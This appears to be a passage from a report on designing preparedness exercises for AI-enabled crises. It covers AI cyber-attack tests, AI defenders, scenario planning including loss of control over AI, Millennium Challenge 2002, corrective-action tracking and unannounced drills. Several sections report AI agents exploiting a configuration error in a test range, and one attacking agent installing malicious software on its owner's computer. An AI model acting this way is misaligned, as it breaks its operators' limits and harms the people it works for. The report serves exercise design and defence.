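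Haigh also cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond, and a configuration error let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. But AISI expects that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. Organisers can reasonably assume that the best models usually succeed against a small network that nobody is watching, but they should not decide in advance what happens once defenders respond, because the exercise is meant to test that.

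Organisers also have to decide who would have such a model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, downloadable models would match a closed model released in December 2026 on these tasks between April and July 2027. AISI does not claim that open models will match the most recent jumps in closed models' abilities. Still, organisers planning an exercise a year ahead could sensibly give its criminals the abilities that only the leading companies' models have today.

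The abilities a scenario gives its attacker can go out of date before the exercise takes place. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would grow about 34-fold in the two years between editions of Cyber Storm or GridEx (2^(24/4.7) ≈ 34). Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and so growth of between 58-fold and 28-fold. AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast, and the exact factor hardly matters to a scenario writer. AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Organisers could write the rest of the scenario early and settle the attacker's speed and skill in the last month.

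### Scripts, people and AI agents as attackers

A scripted attack cannot react to the defenders, but every group faces the same one, so organisers can compare the groups. Human attackers can change their methods when a defence works, but they are expensive and differ in skill, even when they follow a common plan, as in Locked Shields.

AI agents might combine the strengths of both, because they can react to the defence and organisers can run them many times. AISI's December tests support the claim that they can react. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and repaired their own tools. According to Help Net Security, AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. The models also used the configuration error, so organisers who use an AI attacker should expect it to exploit mistakes in the exercise network that a script would not. AISI kept internet access off during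 the tests, and organisers should do the same.

Repeating a test under the same conditions is harder than it sounds. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes a test in which an automated attacker repeatedly attacks eight computers while an AI agent adjusts their defences. The computers ran a commercial Microsoft security product that also acts on its own. In early trials, alerts left over from previous runs made the product treat the computers as high-risk. It then isolated machines and blocked the attacker so early that several runs in a row produced almost no data. The researchers had to clear the alerts between runs to compare the runs fairly.

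The Microsoft product also makes it hard to tell why an attack failed. The AI defender may have chosen a good setting, or the product may have stopped the attack by itself. An exercise therefore needs a log of which system took each action. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the automated attacker, but the difficulties they report do not make their product look better.

### AI on the defending side

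*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes a small randomised trial of an AI defender at NATO's 2022 Cyber Coalition exercise. Six teams each had a list of objectives, which included stopping the other teams from achieving theirs. Each team also monitored a simulated local power grid that supported its network. The researchers gave a prototype AI agent to half the teams, chosen at random. They judged its value by the teams' own reports and by how long systems stayed up.

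Random assignment was a good choice because it stops the best teams from choosing the agent for themselves. But the trial had only six teams. There are 20 ways to choose three of them, so even a useless agent would have a 1 in 20 chance of going to the three teams with the best uptime. Rankings alone could not have provided stronger evidence than that. The teams were also competing, so an agent that helped one team could lower another's uptime, which would exaggerate the agent's benefit.

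Blakely and colleagues conclude that the prototype's automated responses and its interaction with operators needed more development. The trial is now most useful as a design that organisers could repeat with current AI. They could learn more from the same six teams by having them swap halfway through, so that every team works both with and without the agent.

In April 2026 an AI team competed against students in the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Ten teams of eight students, each the winner of a regional contest, defended a computer network against security professionals for two days, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Anthropic entered an eleventh team of up to 32 AI agents, which worked with little help from the company's employees and finished seventh.

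The AI team's rank is a poor measure of how AI defenders compare with students, because the two faced different attackers. Beating four regional champions is still a respectable result for software working mostly on its own. Two of the professionals, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, attacked the AI team while their colleagues attacked the students, so any difference in skill between the pair and their colleagues would have skewed the rank. The pair relied so heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that they sometimes left to get food while it kept working. The defending agents also used Anthropic's technology, so both sides' agents may have overlooked the same weaknesses. Next year's organisers could fix most of these problems by rotating the attackers among all the teams.

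Scenario writers can also draw on the attackers' experience. During one lunch break, an agent noticed that a team had installed new software. It found the default password, broke in and began sharing the password with the other agents. Another attacker's agent started installing malicious software on its owner's computer to see what the software would do. Scenarios about AI attackers seldom include blunders like this, although one could give defenders their first warning.

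Researchers at Locked Shields have been working towards a fully automated blue team since 2021. In their design, sensors collect network traffic, event logs and users' complaints in a shared database. AI models interpret the data, and a control program decides whether to change a firewall rule, restart a machine or answer a user. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) reviews how language models could improve the design. It proposes starting with users' complaints, written reports, faulty settings and combining data from several sources. Complaints and reports are sensible places to start because an invented detail in a report should do less damage than a wrong command to a firewall.

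The researchers also published traffic and logs from the rehearsal for Locked Shields 2024 to help others train and test such systems. The dataset covers about 13,000 network addresses, of which 372 belonged to the red team. A widely used intrusion detector raised many alarms when nobody was attacking. An AI trained on the data might do better, but Dijk and colleagues point out that real attacks are more subtle and varied, so it might also learn patterns that suit only the exercise. They want a test network that automated attackers could use all year, because annual exercises make progress slow.

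Pihelgas, one of the researchers, took part in the rehearsal for the 2026 exercise. His team has tried AI agents on jobs such as sorting alerts and deciding which incidents threaten a service. In one experiment, several computers had the same weakness, and the agent on each found it separately, at slightly different times. The agents would have been faster if they had shared what they found, as the attacking agents in the collegiate contest shared a password. Pihelgas gives no scores and was writing on the website of Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, so his account is more a lead for further tests than a result.

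### Choosing scenarios for threats without precedent

Making simulated attackers faster and more adaptive does not help if the organisers have chosen the wrong crisis. Influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government's preparations did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. The US government once based its planning on 15 national scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses both examples to argue against preparing mainly for the crises that seem most likely. In capability-based planning, a government instead works out what it would need to be able to do in many different crises, without estimating how likely each one is.

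Planners first collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. They choose three yes-or-no questions, called axes, and find a scenario for each of the eight combinations of answers. They have to declare the axes in advance so that critics can see what the choice leaves out. For cyberattacks, the researchers asked whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the AI, and whether the AI or a person takes the decisive step. The examples in this table are invented.

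| Does anyone intend the harm? | Who has the AI? | Who takes the decisive step? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Few | AI | A hostile state releases an agent that disables hospital records |
| Yes | Few | A person | The state's hackers use a secret model to plan the attack, then carry it out themselves |
| Yes | Many | AI | Dozens of gangs set copies of a free model loose on hospitals |
| Yes | Many | A person | Thousands of amateurs follow a free model's advice |
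| No | Few | AI | A supplier's maintenance agent deletes records at every hospital it serves |
| No | Few | A person | The supplier's engineers approve a faulty update that AI wrote |
| No | Many | AI | Scheduling agents from many companies overload a shared booking system |
| No | Many | A person | Staff at 40 hospitals separately install the same faulty code |

An organiser who thinks of AI threats as attacks might never write the last four scenarios in the table. The table's axes don't include speed, so all eight crises could unfold over a fortnight. Speed is also missing from the researchers' full list of six possible axes, which includes whether the harm is tangible and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Adding speed to the three axes above would double the number of scenarios to 16. Mengesha and colleagues accept that another team would choose different axes, and their method makes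 that choice explicit without ensuring that it is right.

They applied the method to four kinds of crisis: cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control over AI and the use of AI to concentrate power. That gave them just under 30 scenarios, and they listed 65 capabilities that a government might need. Each capability combines an action with a target, such as "contain" with "a deployed AI system". For each scenario, raters first answer three yes-or-no questions:

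- Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then rate its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales. In the maintenance example, the government would need a way to contain the supplier's agent. It probably could not do so in time if nobody knew whom to call. The response might still succeed without government action, because the supplier could switch the agent off. Containment would be very effective if it came early, but every hospital would lose its maintenance for a while.

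A government can then choose a rule for prioritising capabilities. One cautious rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least partly effective and its side effects are not severe. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules, so a government could start on these before agreeing on a strategy. Under a rule that counted only scenarios in which a capability would change the course of a crisis, containing a deployed AI system ranked first, with 32 per cent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent.

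These results are only illustrative, because the pilot rated just 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and the researchers did the rating themselves. A full assessment would rate all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios, which makes 1,820 pairs, each with several ratings and ideally several raters. "Mobilising institutions" may also have scored well because it is so broad that it would probably help a little in almost any crisis.

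The most worrying result is that raters judged some loss-of-control scenarios to need up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If they are right, a response that needs 12 capabilities would be only about 54 per cent reliable, even if each capability were independent and 95 per cent reliable. But raters who are unsure about an unfamiliar crisis may call a capability indispensable because they can't think of a substitute.

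The method estimates what a government would need, and exercises could help show what it already has. For example, if raters believe a government could contain a deployed AI system without preparation, the organisers can test this by asking the duty officer to find out who would give the order and timing how long that takes.

### Language models as players

Mengesha and colleagues also tried using language models to turn written assessments into ratings, but they recommend checking the models against experts before relying on them. The same caution applies when a language model plays the minister. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses were broadly similar to the experts', but they could be more aggressive and differed on individual actions. Telling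 a model that its players were pacifists made no significant difference, and the discussions it simulated contained unrealistically little disagreement. Those models are now several generations old, so organisers would have to repeat the comparison with the model they plan to use.

Running more simulations does not remove a difference between how a model and real decision-makers behave. Suppose 40 per cent of real cabinets would order a counterattack, but a model playing the cabinet does so 60 per cent of the time. A thousand runs would give a figure of about 60 per cent, with a margin of error of only three points either way, but that figure would still be about 20 points too high.

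Hundreds of runs are more useful for finding faults in a scenario. If one playthrough in a hundred leads to a dead end, ten runs have about a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and 300 runs about a 95 per cent chance. Organisers could then fix the scenario before any officials play it. They could also vary one detail at a time, such as the attacker's speed or the quality of the intelligence, and use human players to check the few changes that seemed to matter.

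Simulated players may help to predict what a group of officials would choose, but they cannot show whether a real duty officer would answer the telephone, and they give her no practice. A researcher could test the predictions by giving a model a scenario that several human groups have already played, provided nobody had published the results where the model might have learned them. If the model's choices matched the groups' choices across two or three such scenarios, organisers would have some reason to trust it on a small variation, such as an attack that takes 15 hours instead of a week.

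## Artificial conditions, rewritten scripts and the wish to avoid visible failure

A fast enough simulated attacker can end an exercise soon after it starts. If the fictional health ministry loses all 40 hospitals before 9:40, the organisers still have officials in the room and a minister due at three o'clock. They can stop, continue from the collapse, or restore the hospitals and start again on easier terms. Starting again may be the best way to train the officials, but it can make any later success nearly worthless as evidence of readiness. The US military faced this choice in 2002, and people still dispute its decision.

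### Which way each artificiality pushes

Organisers can't avoid artificial conditions, most of which can make performance look better or worse than it would be in a real crisis. But they can work out how each condition affects the result.

| Condition | How it can make performance look better | How it can make performance look worse |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Staff reread the plan, correct the contact list and cancel leave | Defenders get no ordinary weeks in which to spot an intruder early |
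| Chosen players | The most capable people take part | The people who know the plan best are running the exercise or busy with real work |
| Compressed time | Nobody gets tired or hands over to another shift | Slow measures, such as winning over the public, have no time to work |
| Assumed resources | Players use staff or equipment that does not exist | The script leaves out help that would really come |
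| Fixed end | The exercise stops before supplies run out | A slow but sound response looks like a failure |

Advance notice and the choice of players usually make an exercise overstate readiness. Before Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large American war game, the organisers spent 18 months working with one army headquarters. That June the army sent it to Afghanistan, and another took its place with less than two weeks to prepare. General Buck Kernan, who was in charge, said at a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), that a standing team of 55 planners got the replacement ready in days instead of weeks or months. The unplanned change made the exercise a better test of the planners, because people seldom get 18 months' notice of a real crisis.

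Assumed resources also usually make participants look more prepared than they are. In the war game Millennium Challenge 2002, which was set in 2007, the American side fired 117 missiles that the simulation treated as able to stop ballistic missiles, but the first 50 with that ability were not due until 2008. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who commanded the opposing side, gives these figures in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) and warns readers to draw "absolutely no conclusions" from the success of the missile defences.

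Compressed time and a fixed end are harder to correct for. Kernan said attempts to influence an enemy's population take time, so his staff had to guess at their eventual effect. *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones 1985), a RAND study of loosely scripted games, noted that such games can rarely cover a crisis from beginning to end. If the ministry's exercise stops on Wednesday, nobody learns whether the hospitals would have recovered by Friday or run out of staff.

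### Millennium Challenge 2002

Congress ordered the war game, and U.S. Joint Forces Command, which Kernan headed, ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which is based on interviews with most of the senior officials involved, reports that the game cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, some on live manoeuvres and some at computer simulations. The game mainly tested "rapid decisive operations", the idea of using superior information to win quickly.

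Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a blue team of 350, which played the American force in the Persian Gulf. Van Riper's red team of 90 played a regional enemy that most people took to be Iraq or Iran. Kernan promised beforehand that the exercise would be "free play" and that the red team could win.

Blue began with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper tried twice to open talks, failed, and decided to strike first. He knew that Blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier. His forces fired missiles at the fleet from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats loaded with explosives rammed it. Nineteen ships sank, including the aircraft carrier. Bell admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy", and Van Riper told Zenko that the attack took five or perhaps ten minutes.

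Live troops were still waiting to practise an airborne and amphibious landing, so Kernan told the organisers to refloat the ships. The organisers counted four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. In his report, Van Riper explains that they reached this number by working backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

The organisers also restricted what Red could do next. They had limited fighting at night from the start because they were short of staff, and they changed the night rules on 28 and 29 July. Under the final version, only Blue could start a fight on land. The organisers also forbade Red to shoot at the aircraft carrying the landing force, told it to put its air defences where Blue could destroy them, and refused to let it use chemical weapons.

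On 29 July the exercise director began giving orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper complained to Kernan, who told him he was playing out of character. Van Riper then told his team to follow the chief of staff, gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

From then on, the organisers decided more and more of the results themselves. When Blue lacked the strength to take four disputed islands, the organisers had the defenders of two surrender. Blue could not find the Red commander in the simulation, so the organisers supplied his location every day until his scheduled death on 9 August. Blue achieved most of its objectives.

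In its official 752-page final report, U.S. Joint Forces Command calls the event the "most extensive and realistic assessment" of its ideas so far. According to The Spokesman-Review, the report also describes the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". Yet Zenko quotes a passage from the same report in which the command concedes that the organisers constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", which ensured a Blue victory.

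### The organisers' reply, and when a restart is legitimate

Kernan defended Millennium Challenge by saying it was mainly an experiment. It had to test 11 major concepts and more than 70 smaller initiatives, and train thousands of troops. He had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. In a real war, he said, a commander who found chemical weapons on the landing ground would wait or land elsewhere, but the exercise had neither the time nor the space to do so.

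He also argued that the sinking was partly an artefact of the exercise. The live ships had to stay in training lanes close to shore, and the software put the simulated ships in the same place, although the navy would normally fight from over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because those defences kept firing at civilian traffic.

Van Riper's report addresses some of this. The software had made it impossible for Blue to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, so a retired naval officer recalculated the losses without any of those hits and found that only one fewer ship would have sunk. But the recalculation left the fleet near the shore and did not restore its defences against other missiles. The attack is therefore weak evidence that a real fleet would have lost 19 ships, but better evidence that Blue's commanders did not expect Red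 to strike first. A 15 July intelligence summary had described signs that Red was training for such an attack.

Refloating the ships was reasonable, because much of what the organisers wanted to learn did not depend on who was winning. For example, the force commander directed the landing partly from an aircraft, in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders, and lost communications for only about 15 minutes. That is useful evidence about the equipment. The exercise also trained Bell's team, who used the lessons of the first attack to fend off later ones.

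The organisers stopped Red from making its own decisions, so after 29 July Blue's progress could no longer show whether rapid decisive operations would defeat an enemy that adapts, which was their central question. Organisers can legitimately restart an exercise if they record the first result, state what they have changed and report the second attempt separately. To test whether a plan works, they also have to leave the opponent as free as before.

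Reporting only the last attempt can make a poor plan look good. If a plan works 30 per cent of the time and the organisers rerun the exercise up to twice after a failure, they will end with a success about 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66), even if nobody learns anything between attempts.

Kernan's conclusions were more modest than the scripted victory might suggest. He had expected some of the ideas to fail, according to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*. Zenko writes that officials told the press every major concept had been validated, but at the September briefing Kernan put forward only two of the four main concepts and said of another that "it ain't ready yet". However, the command's analysis plan had defined success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of rapid decisive operations, so no result could have counted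 as a reason to abandon the idea.

### Why sponsors want a success

Joint Forces Command developed the ideas, ran the test, supplied the referees and wrote the report. A sponsor that referees its own exercise can change the rules, which gives it more influence over the result than a team playing for points at Locked Shields. In the command's exercise the year before, the referees announced that American forces had destroyed all 21 of Red's buried missiles, though the blue commander had never known where they were. The command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its ideas. Its leaders were probably under pressure to show results, because GAO, which audits the government for Congress, had found in 2002 that no recommendation from such experiments had yet been approved or implemented.

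The opponent, Van Riper, may also have had motives. He was a well-known sceptic of the new ideas, and Zenko writes that he set out to win to expose their shortcomings. This is a reason to read his detailed account alongside Kernan's, though it does not make his account wrong.

Officials who find that their minister's plan does not work may also reasonably worry that telling her will harm their careers. Van Riper had already retired, so he had no promotion to lose. Bell was still serving, and the army made him a four-star general soon afterwards. He joked that his superiors must have thought he had learned something from the beating. His case shows that a visible failure need not end a career, though he was officially the winner of the exercise.

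Politicians can make a bad result even less welcome by praising an exercise in advance, as defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld did when he visited the command. Afterwards they can cite a success without mentioning the conditions of the exercise.

Secrecy makes such claims hard to check. Some secrecy is justified, because enemies could learn from an honest report where to attack, but it also protects sponsors from criticism. Van Riper classified his report as secret, and Kernan said in 2002 that much of the material would be releasable. A researcher requested the report in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it 11 years later, after five agencies had reviewed it (National Security Archive, 2024). The British government also withheld its report on Cygnus, a 2016 pandemic exercise, for years.

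Concealing a failure can also backfire. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, write that the command's credibility never recovered from Millennium Challenge. Anderson had been on the red team.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that organisations write plans for disasters they have little hope of controlling, such as huge oil spills or nuclear war, largely to convince the public and themselves that they are in control. He called these plans "fantasy documents". A scripted exercise can make such a plan look tested. Plans for AI-enabled crises could easily become fantasy documents because officials have so little experience to check them against. But such a plan can also be an honest first attempt, and one sign of this is that the organisation lets people try to make it fail.

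Many organisers adopt "no-fault" rules, under which nobody is blamed for a mistake, although Clarke's argument might suggest that exercises should have harsher consequences. They do so because people disclose more when failure carries no penalty. A duty officer who fears for her job is unlikely to volunteer that she can't find the contact list, and evaluators may not notice.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different people. A ministry can leave the duty officer's name out of its report and still disclose that the alert failed. No-fault rules do harm when they also protect the plan, or the minister who approved it, from criticism.

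### What happened to the corrective actions

Even an exercise that exposes failures does little for readiness if nobody fixes them. The U.S. Code section *Remedial action management program* requires FEMA to track remedial actions from exercises and real events, but auditors have repeatedly found the tracking incomplete.

TOPOFF 4, a national exercise about a radioactive bomb, produced 54 corrective actions. *FEMA's Implementation of Recommendations from Top Officials 4* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2010) reports that FEMA built ten of them into the next large exercise, in 2009. FEMA explained that most of the others were not relevant because the 2009 exercise was about preventing attacks, and that other agencies had practised some of them. This was a fair reason not to retest everything at once, but five of the ten were only to consider, evaluate or investigate something, which an agency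 can do without changing anything.

The inspectors also found that some agencies had never named anyone to follow up their actions, and that agencies often did not replace a named person who left. FEMA had no power to make agencies fill the role. Its managers admitted that they had emphasized running exercises more than fixing the problems.

The DHS Office of Inspector General reported that FEMA had not prioritised its corrective actions or given clear guidance on tracking them (*FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises*, 2012). According to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, agencies had completed fewer than 40 per cent of the corrective actions from national exercises (*FEMA National Level Exercises Lessons Not Realized*, 2012).

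GAO's *Emergency Preparedness* (2014) gives a much better picture. It covers five departments. The table shows how many actions the departments reported as closed by November 2014.

| Event | Actions closed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National exercise, May 2010 (nuclear explosion) | 98 of 104 | 94% |
| National exercise, May 2011 (earthquake) | 73 of 75 | 97% |
| Hurricane Sandy, October 2012 | 63 of 102 | 62% |

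The departments had had only two years to act on the lessons of the hurricane, which probably explains some of the gap between the hurricane and the exercises. A real disaster may also expose problems that are harder to fix. The figures are higher than in 2012, perhaps because of two more years of work, a different set of actions or a looser definition of "closed".

Closing an action could mean different things. The Defense Department closed an action on the command of National Guard troops after two years of working sessions and a formal instruction. The Energy Department closed one on monitoring fuel supplies while saying it "is addressing" the problem with a new mapping platform. An action on helping fire departments communicate with one another was still open more than four years after the exercise.

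FEMA could not check most of these reports because the departments did not send them. GAO had recommended in 2009 that departments send them, and FEMA's 2012 plan said that its database would track every federal action. GAO found that by 2014 only the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, and the health department had updated their entries. In 2018 FEMA set up procedures for a working group of agencies, and the group had tracked 19 actions by May. GAO then marked its recommendation as implemented.

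Two years later, GAO found that FEMA still had no formal mechanism to track corrective actions and had completed after-action reviews for only 29 per cent of disasters from 2017 to 2019. FEMA has since introduced a "Continuous Improvement Program" and an "Issue Resolution System", according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026). But the results of national exercises are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether agencies now complete more corrective actions.

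The national exercise that began in April 2026 and ends in 2027 is about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so its results will matter for AI-enabled crises. Follow-up may suffer again. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (August 2026) warned that staff cuts might affect the agency's readiness, and a short-staffed agency could easily put corrective actions last.

### Remedies and what they cost

Organisers can write down before the exercise what would count as failure. The ministry might decide that its plan has failed if fewer than 36 of 40 hospitals confirm the alert within an hour. This stops anyone from redefining success afterwards, but fixed criteria may not cover the most interesting thing that happens. Evaluators should therefore also record surprises, separately from the verdict.

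Outside evaluators have less reason to protect the plan, but they cost money, need security clearances and may take months to understand an organisation that its own staff know well. Working outside the agency also does not guarantee independence. Government Executive (2019) reported that the inspector general who oversees FEMA had to retract overly positive reports on its disaster work. Evaluators should at least not depend on the sponsor for their next contract.

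An opponent who is free to act may disrupt the timetable, which is expensive when troops or ambulances are waiting. Organisers can avoid most of that cost by splitting the event into a simulated test and a training session. Kernan said he would prefer to test ideas in simulation, where organisers can stop, reset and try again. In the morning, the ministry could let a simulated AI attacker act without restrictions and record the result. In the afternoon, hospital staff would practise working on paper regardless of that result, so nobody would need to intervene on the defenders' behalf to keep the training on schedule.

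Publishing the fixes puts pressure on agencies to finish them, but it could also help attackers. A government might therefore publish only the number of overdue actions in each department at first, and release the details of each fix once it is complete. Agencies might respond by writing actions that are easy to close. To prevent this, each action could include a test that it has to pass, which would also make it easier to follow the inspectors' 2012 advice to confirm fixes in a later exercise or a real event. For example, "Consider alternatives to email" would become "reach all 40 hospitals within an hour with the email switched off".

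## Unannounced tests and tests on live systems

Organisers can test people without warning, or attack real systems instead of simulated ones. Health researchers have run unannounced tests for more than twenty years, and financial regulators have professional testers attack banks' real computers. These tests give better evidence of how people behave on an ordinary working day than announced exercises do, but only for the small part of a crisis that organisers can safely stage.

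### Actors in emergency departments

Between December 2015 and May 2016, actors walked into 49 New York City emergency departments and said they had recently had a fever. Some had a painted rash and said they had been to Europe, which suggested measles. Others described respiratory symptoms and travel to the Middle East, which suggested MERS, a dangerous coronavirus disease. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reports that at most two employees at each hospital knew about the drill. One of these employees accompanied an evaluator, who watched the staff and filled in a standard form. A hospital passed if staff gave the patient a mask and isolated him, and failed if he waited more than 30 minutes for triage, the first check of how urgent a case is.

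Staff masked and isolated the patient in 74 of 95 drills, or 78 per cent. Masking took a median of 1.5 minutes and isolation 8.5 minutes, but the slowest cases took 47 and 57 minutes respectively. These medians exclude patients whom staff never masked or isolated, so the typical wait across all 95 drills was somewhat longer.

People read the same results differently. Fierce Healthcare's *'Mystery patient' drills put NYC emergency rooms to the test* reported that the departments "generally performed up to task", while Foote told Healio (2017) that the city was "very vulnerable". The organisers had a standard for passing one drill but none for how many of the city's drills should succeed. A single measles patient in a crowded waiting room can infect many people, so there is good reason to want more than 78 per cent of drills to succeed.

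Foote also said that the system is only as strong as its weakest link, but the figures could look the same if all 49 hospitals were equally unreliable. Nineteen of them, or 39 per cent, failed at least one drill, and each had about two. If every hospital had the same 78 per cent chance of passing a drill, about 39 per cent would fail at least one of two (1 − 0.78² ≈ 0.39). The hospitals that passed twice may therefore just have been lucky, and the city would have to test each hospital many more times to find out which were worse.

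Staff masked and isolated 88 per cent of the patients they asked about travel, but only 21 per cent of the others. Asking probably helped, though staff who remember to ask may also be more careful in other ways, and only 14 patients were not asked.

In the drills, 36 per cent of staff cleaned their hands. That figure would probably be higher in an announced exercise, with an evaluator standing beside the bed. These drills can't show how much higher, because the city did not also run them with notice. The city could tell a random half of the hospitals which day the actor was coming, then compare the two halves to estimate directly how much advance notice improves results.

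### The 2026 drills

Ten years later, *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reported on 73 drills in which actors posed as patients with bird flu. The drills took place in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands, some of them in outpatient clinics and urgent care centres.

| | 2015–16 (95 drills) | 2026 (73 drills) |
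|---|---|---|
| Staff asked about travel | 85% | 80% |
| Staff masked the patient | 88% | 82% |
| Staff isolated the patient | 80% | 71% |
| Staff did both | 78% | 60% |
| Median time to a mask | 1.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Median time to isolation | 8.5 minutes | 11 minutes |

The pass rate was lower even among emergency departments, where staff masked and isolated 23 of 42 patients (55 per cent). Hospitals did not necessarily get worse over the decade, because many of the sites were different and the scenario was harder. The patient had not travelled but had tried to rescue a sick duck in Central Park. Staff asked about contact with sick animals at triage in only 10 per cent of drills. If nobody asked, the actor told the clinician about the duck anyway, but staff recognised the risk of bird flu in only 45 of 71 drills.

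Kyaw and colleagues suggest that the screening questions suited illnesses that travellers bring in. Staff who have learned to look for the signs of earlier cyberattacks could similarly miss an AI-enabled one. A tabletop exercise is unlikely to expose this problem, because players usually know from the start that the meeting is about bird flu or AI.

The 2026 drills were not completely unannounced. Each facility's coordinator received a one-page handout on bird flu after the organisers had scheduled the drill, and some staff may have learned that an actor was coming. Both would make the results look better than they would on an ordinary day. But the actors could not fake a fever, so some clinicians may have been right to doubt that they were ill.

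Unannounced tests do not always find failure. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) describes 50 drills at 41 community health centres in New York, where staff successfully screened 49 of the actors. However, the standard was easier than for the emergency departments, which had to mask and isolate the actor. Staff at the health centres could pass by giving the actor a mask or by referring him to the medical team as a possible infection.

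### Calls to health departments

A doctor who suspects plague or anthrax has to tell the local health department, which should have someone available day and night. RAND tested this by telephone. HealthDay's *Local Health Agencies Faulted on Bioterror Response Times* (2005) reports that only two of 19 agencies met federal standards in the first round, and that some staff ignored calls or gave poor advice.

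RAND's *Live Operators Crucial Factor for Public Health Department Disease-Reporting Hotlines* (2008) describes a larger study with a representative sample of 74 departments. The directors agreed to take part, but RAND asked them not to alert their staff. Callers posed as a doctor or nurse with an urgent case and insisted on speaking to a trained professional. HealthDay's *Health departments slow to respond to disease outbreaks* reports that they made 596 calls between May and October 2006. A director could hardly have kept everyone unusually alert for those six months.

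According to CIDRAP, only 31 per cent of departments met the federal guideline of putting the caller through within 30 minutes. Performance may have been better than this suggests, because each department received about eight calls and a single slow one was enough to lower its rating. If every department had answered 86 per cent of calls in time, about 31 per cent would have had a perfect record (0.864⁸ ≈ 0.31). The average time of 63 minutes could also come from a minority of calls that took many hours. But even if only one call in seven was late, that is a lot when the caller may be reporting anthrax.

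The departments where a person answered the first call did best, and those with automated systems after hours tended to do badly. RAND could see this because it had hundreds of calls to compare, whereas an announced exercise usually tests a hotline once, if at all.

### Threat-led tests of banks

The equivalent in cyber security is threat-led testing, in which testers imitate the attackers whom a particular organisation is most likely to face. British regulators have run a programme called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide*. A test has three main stages:

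1. Intelligence specialists work out who might plausibly attack the bank's most important services, and how.
2. Testers imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems. A few managers know about it, but the people defending the network do not.
3. The testers and defenders go through the attack together and compare what the testers did with what the defenders noticed. The bank then plans its repairs.

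Unlike Locked Shields, such a test can show whether a bank's usual staff would notice an intruder on their own network.

ActuIA's *AI & Banks* explains that Article 26 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on the financial sector's computer systems, provides for threat-led tests. If the European Central Bank's supervisors find serious weaknesses, they can require a repair plan with milestones, deadlines and dedicated resources. FEMA and ENISA could only encourage others to act on their findings, so a supervisor's test is more likely to lead to repairs.

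The UK regulators publish less than the health researchers do. According to Linklaters' *UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023), the regulators previously shared CBEST results only with the firms that took part. They now publish yearly summaries that name no firm. In the United States, CISA runs covert tests on federal agencies and infrastructure operators, and has published accounts of a few of these tests without naming the organisations tested.

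The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) draws on 13 tests. Testers got further where firms had left computers unpatched or badly configured, stored passwords carelessly, or given too many people access to sensitive systems. Some firms did not separate their important systems from the rest of the network. Others had poorly adjusted alarms and noticed the intrusion more slowly. Some helpdesks did little to check who was calling.

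The Bank counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. That figure is hard to interpret because the Bank does not say how many attempts failed or how many the defenders spotted. It also does not say how many of the 13 firms had each weakness, so the summary is good evidence that such weaknesses exist in important financial firms, but not of how common they are. A successful break-in does not mean that a bank is badly defended, since the regulators want the testers to imitate highly capable attackers.

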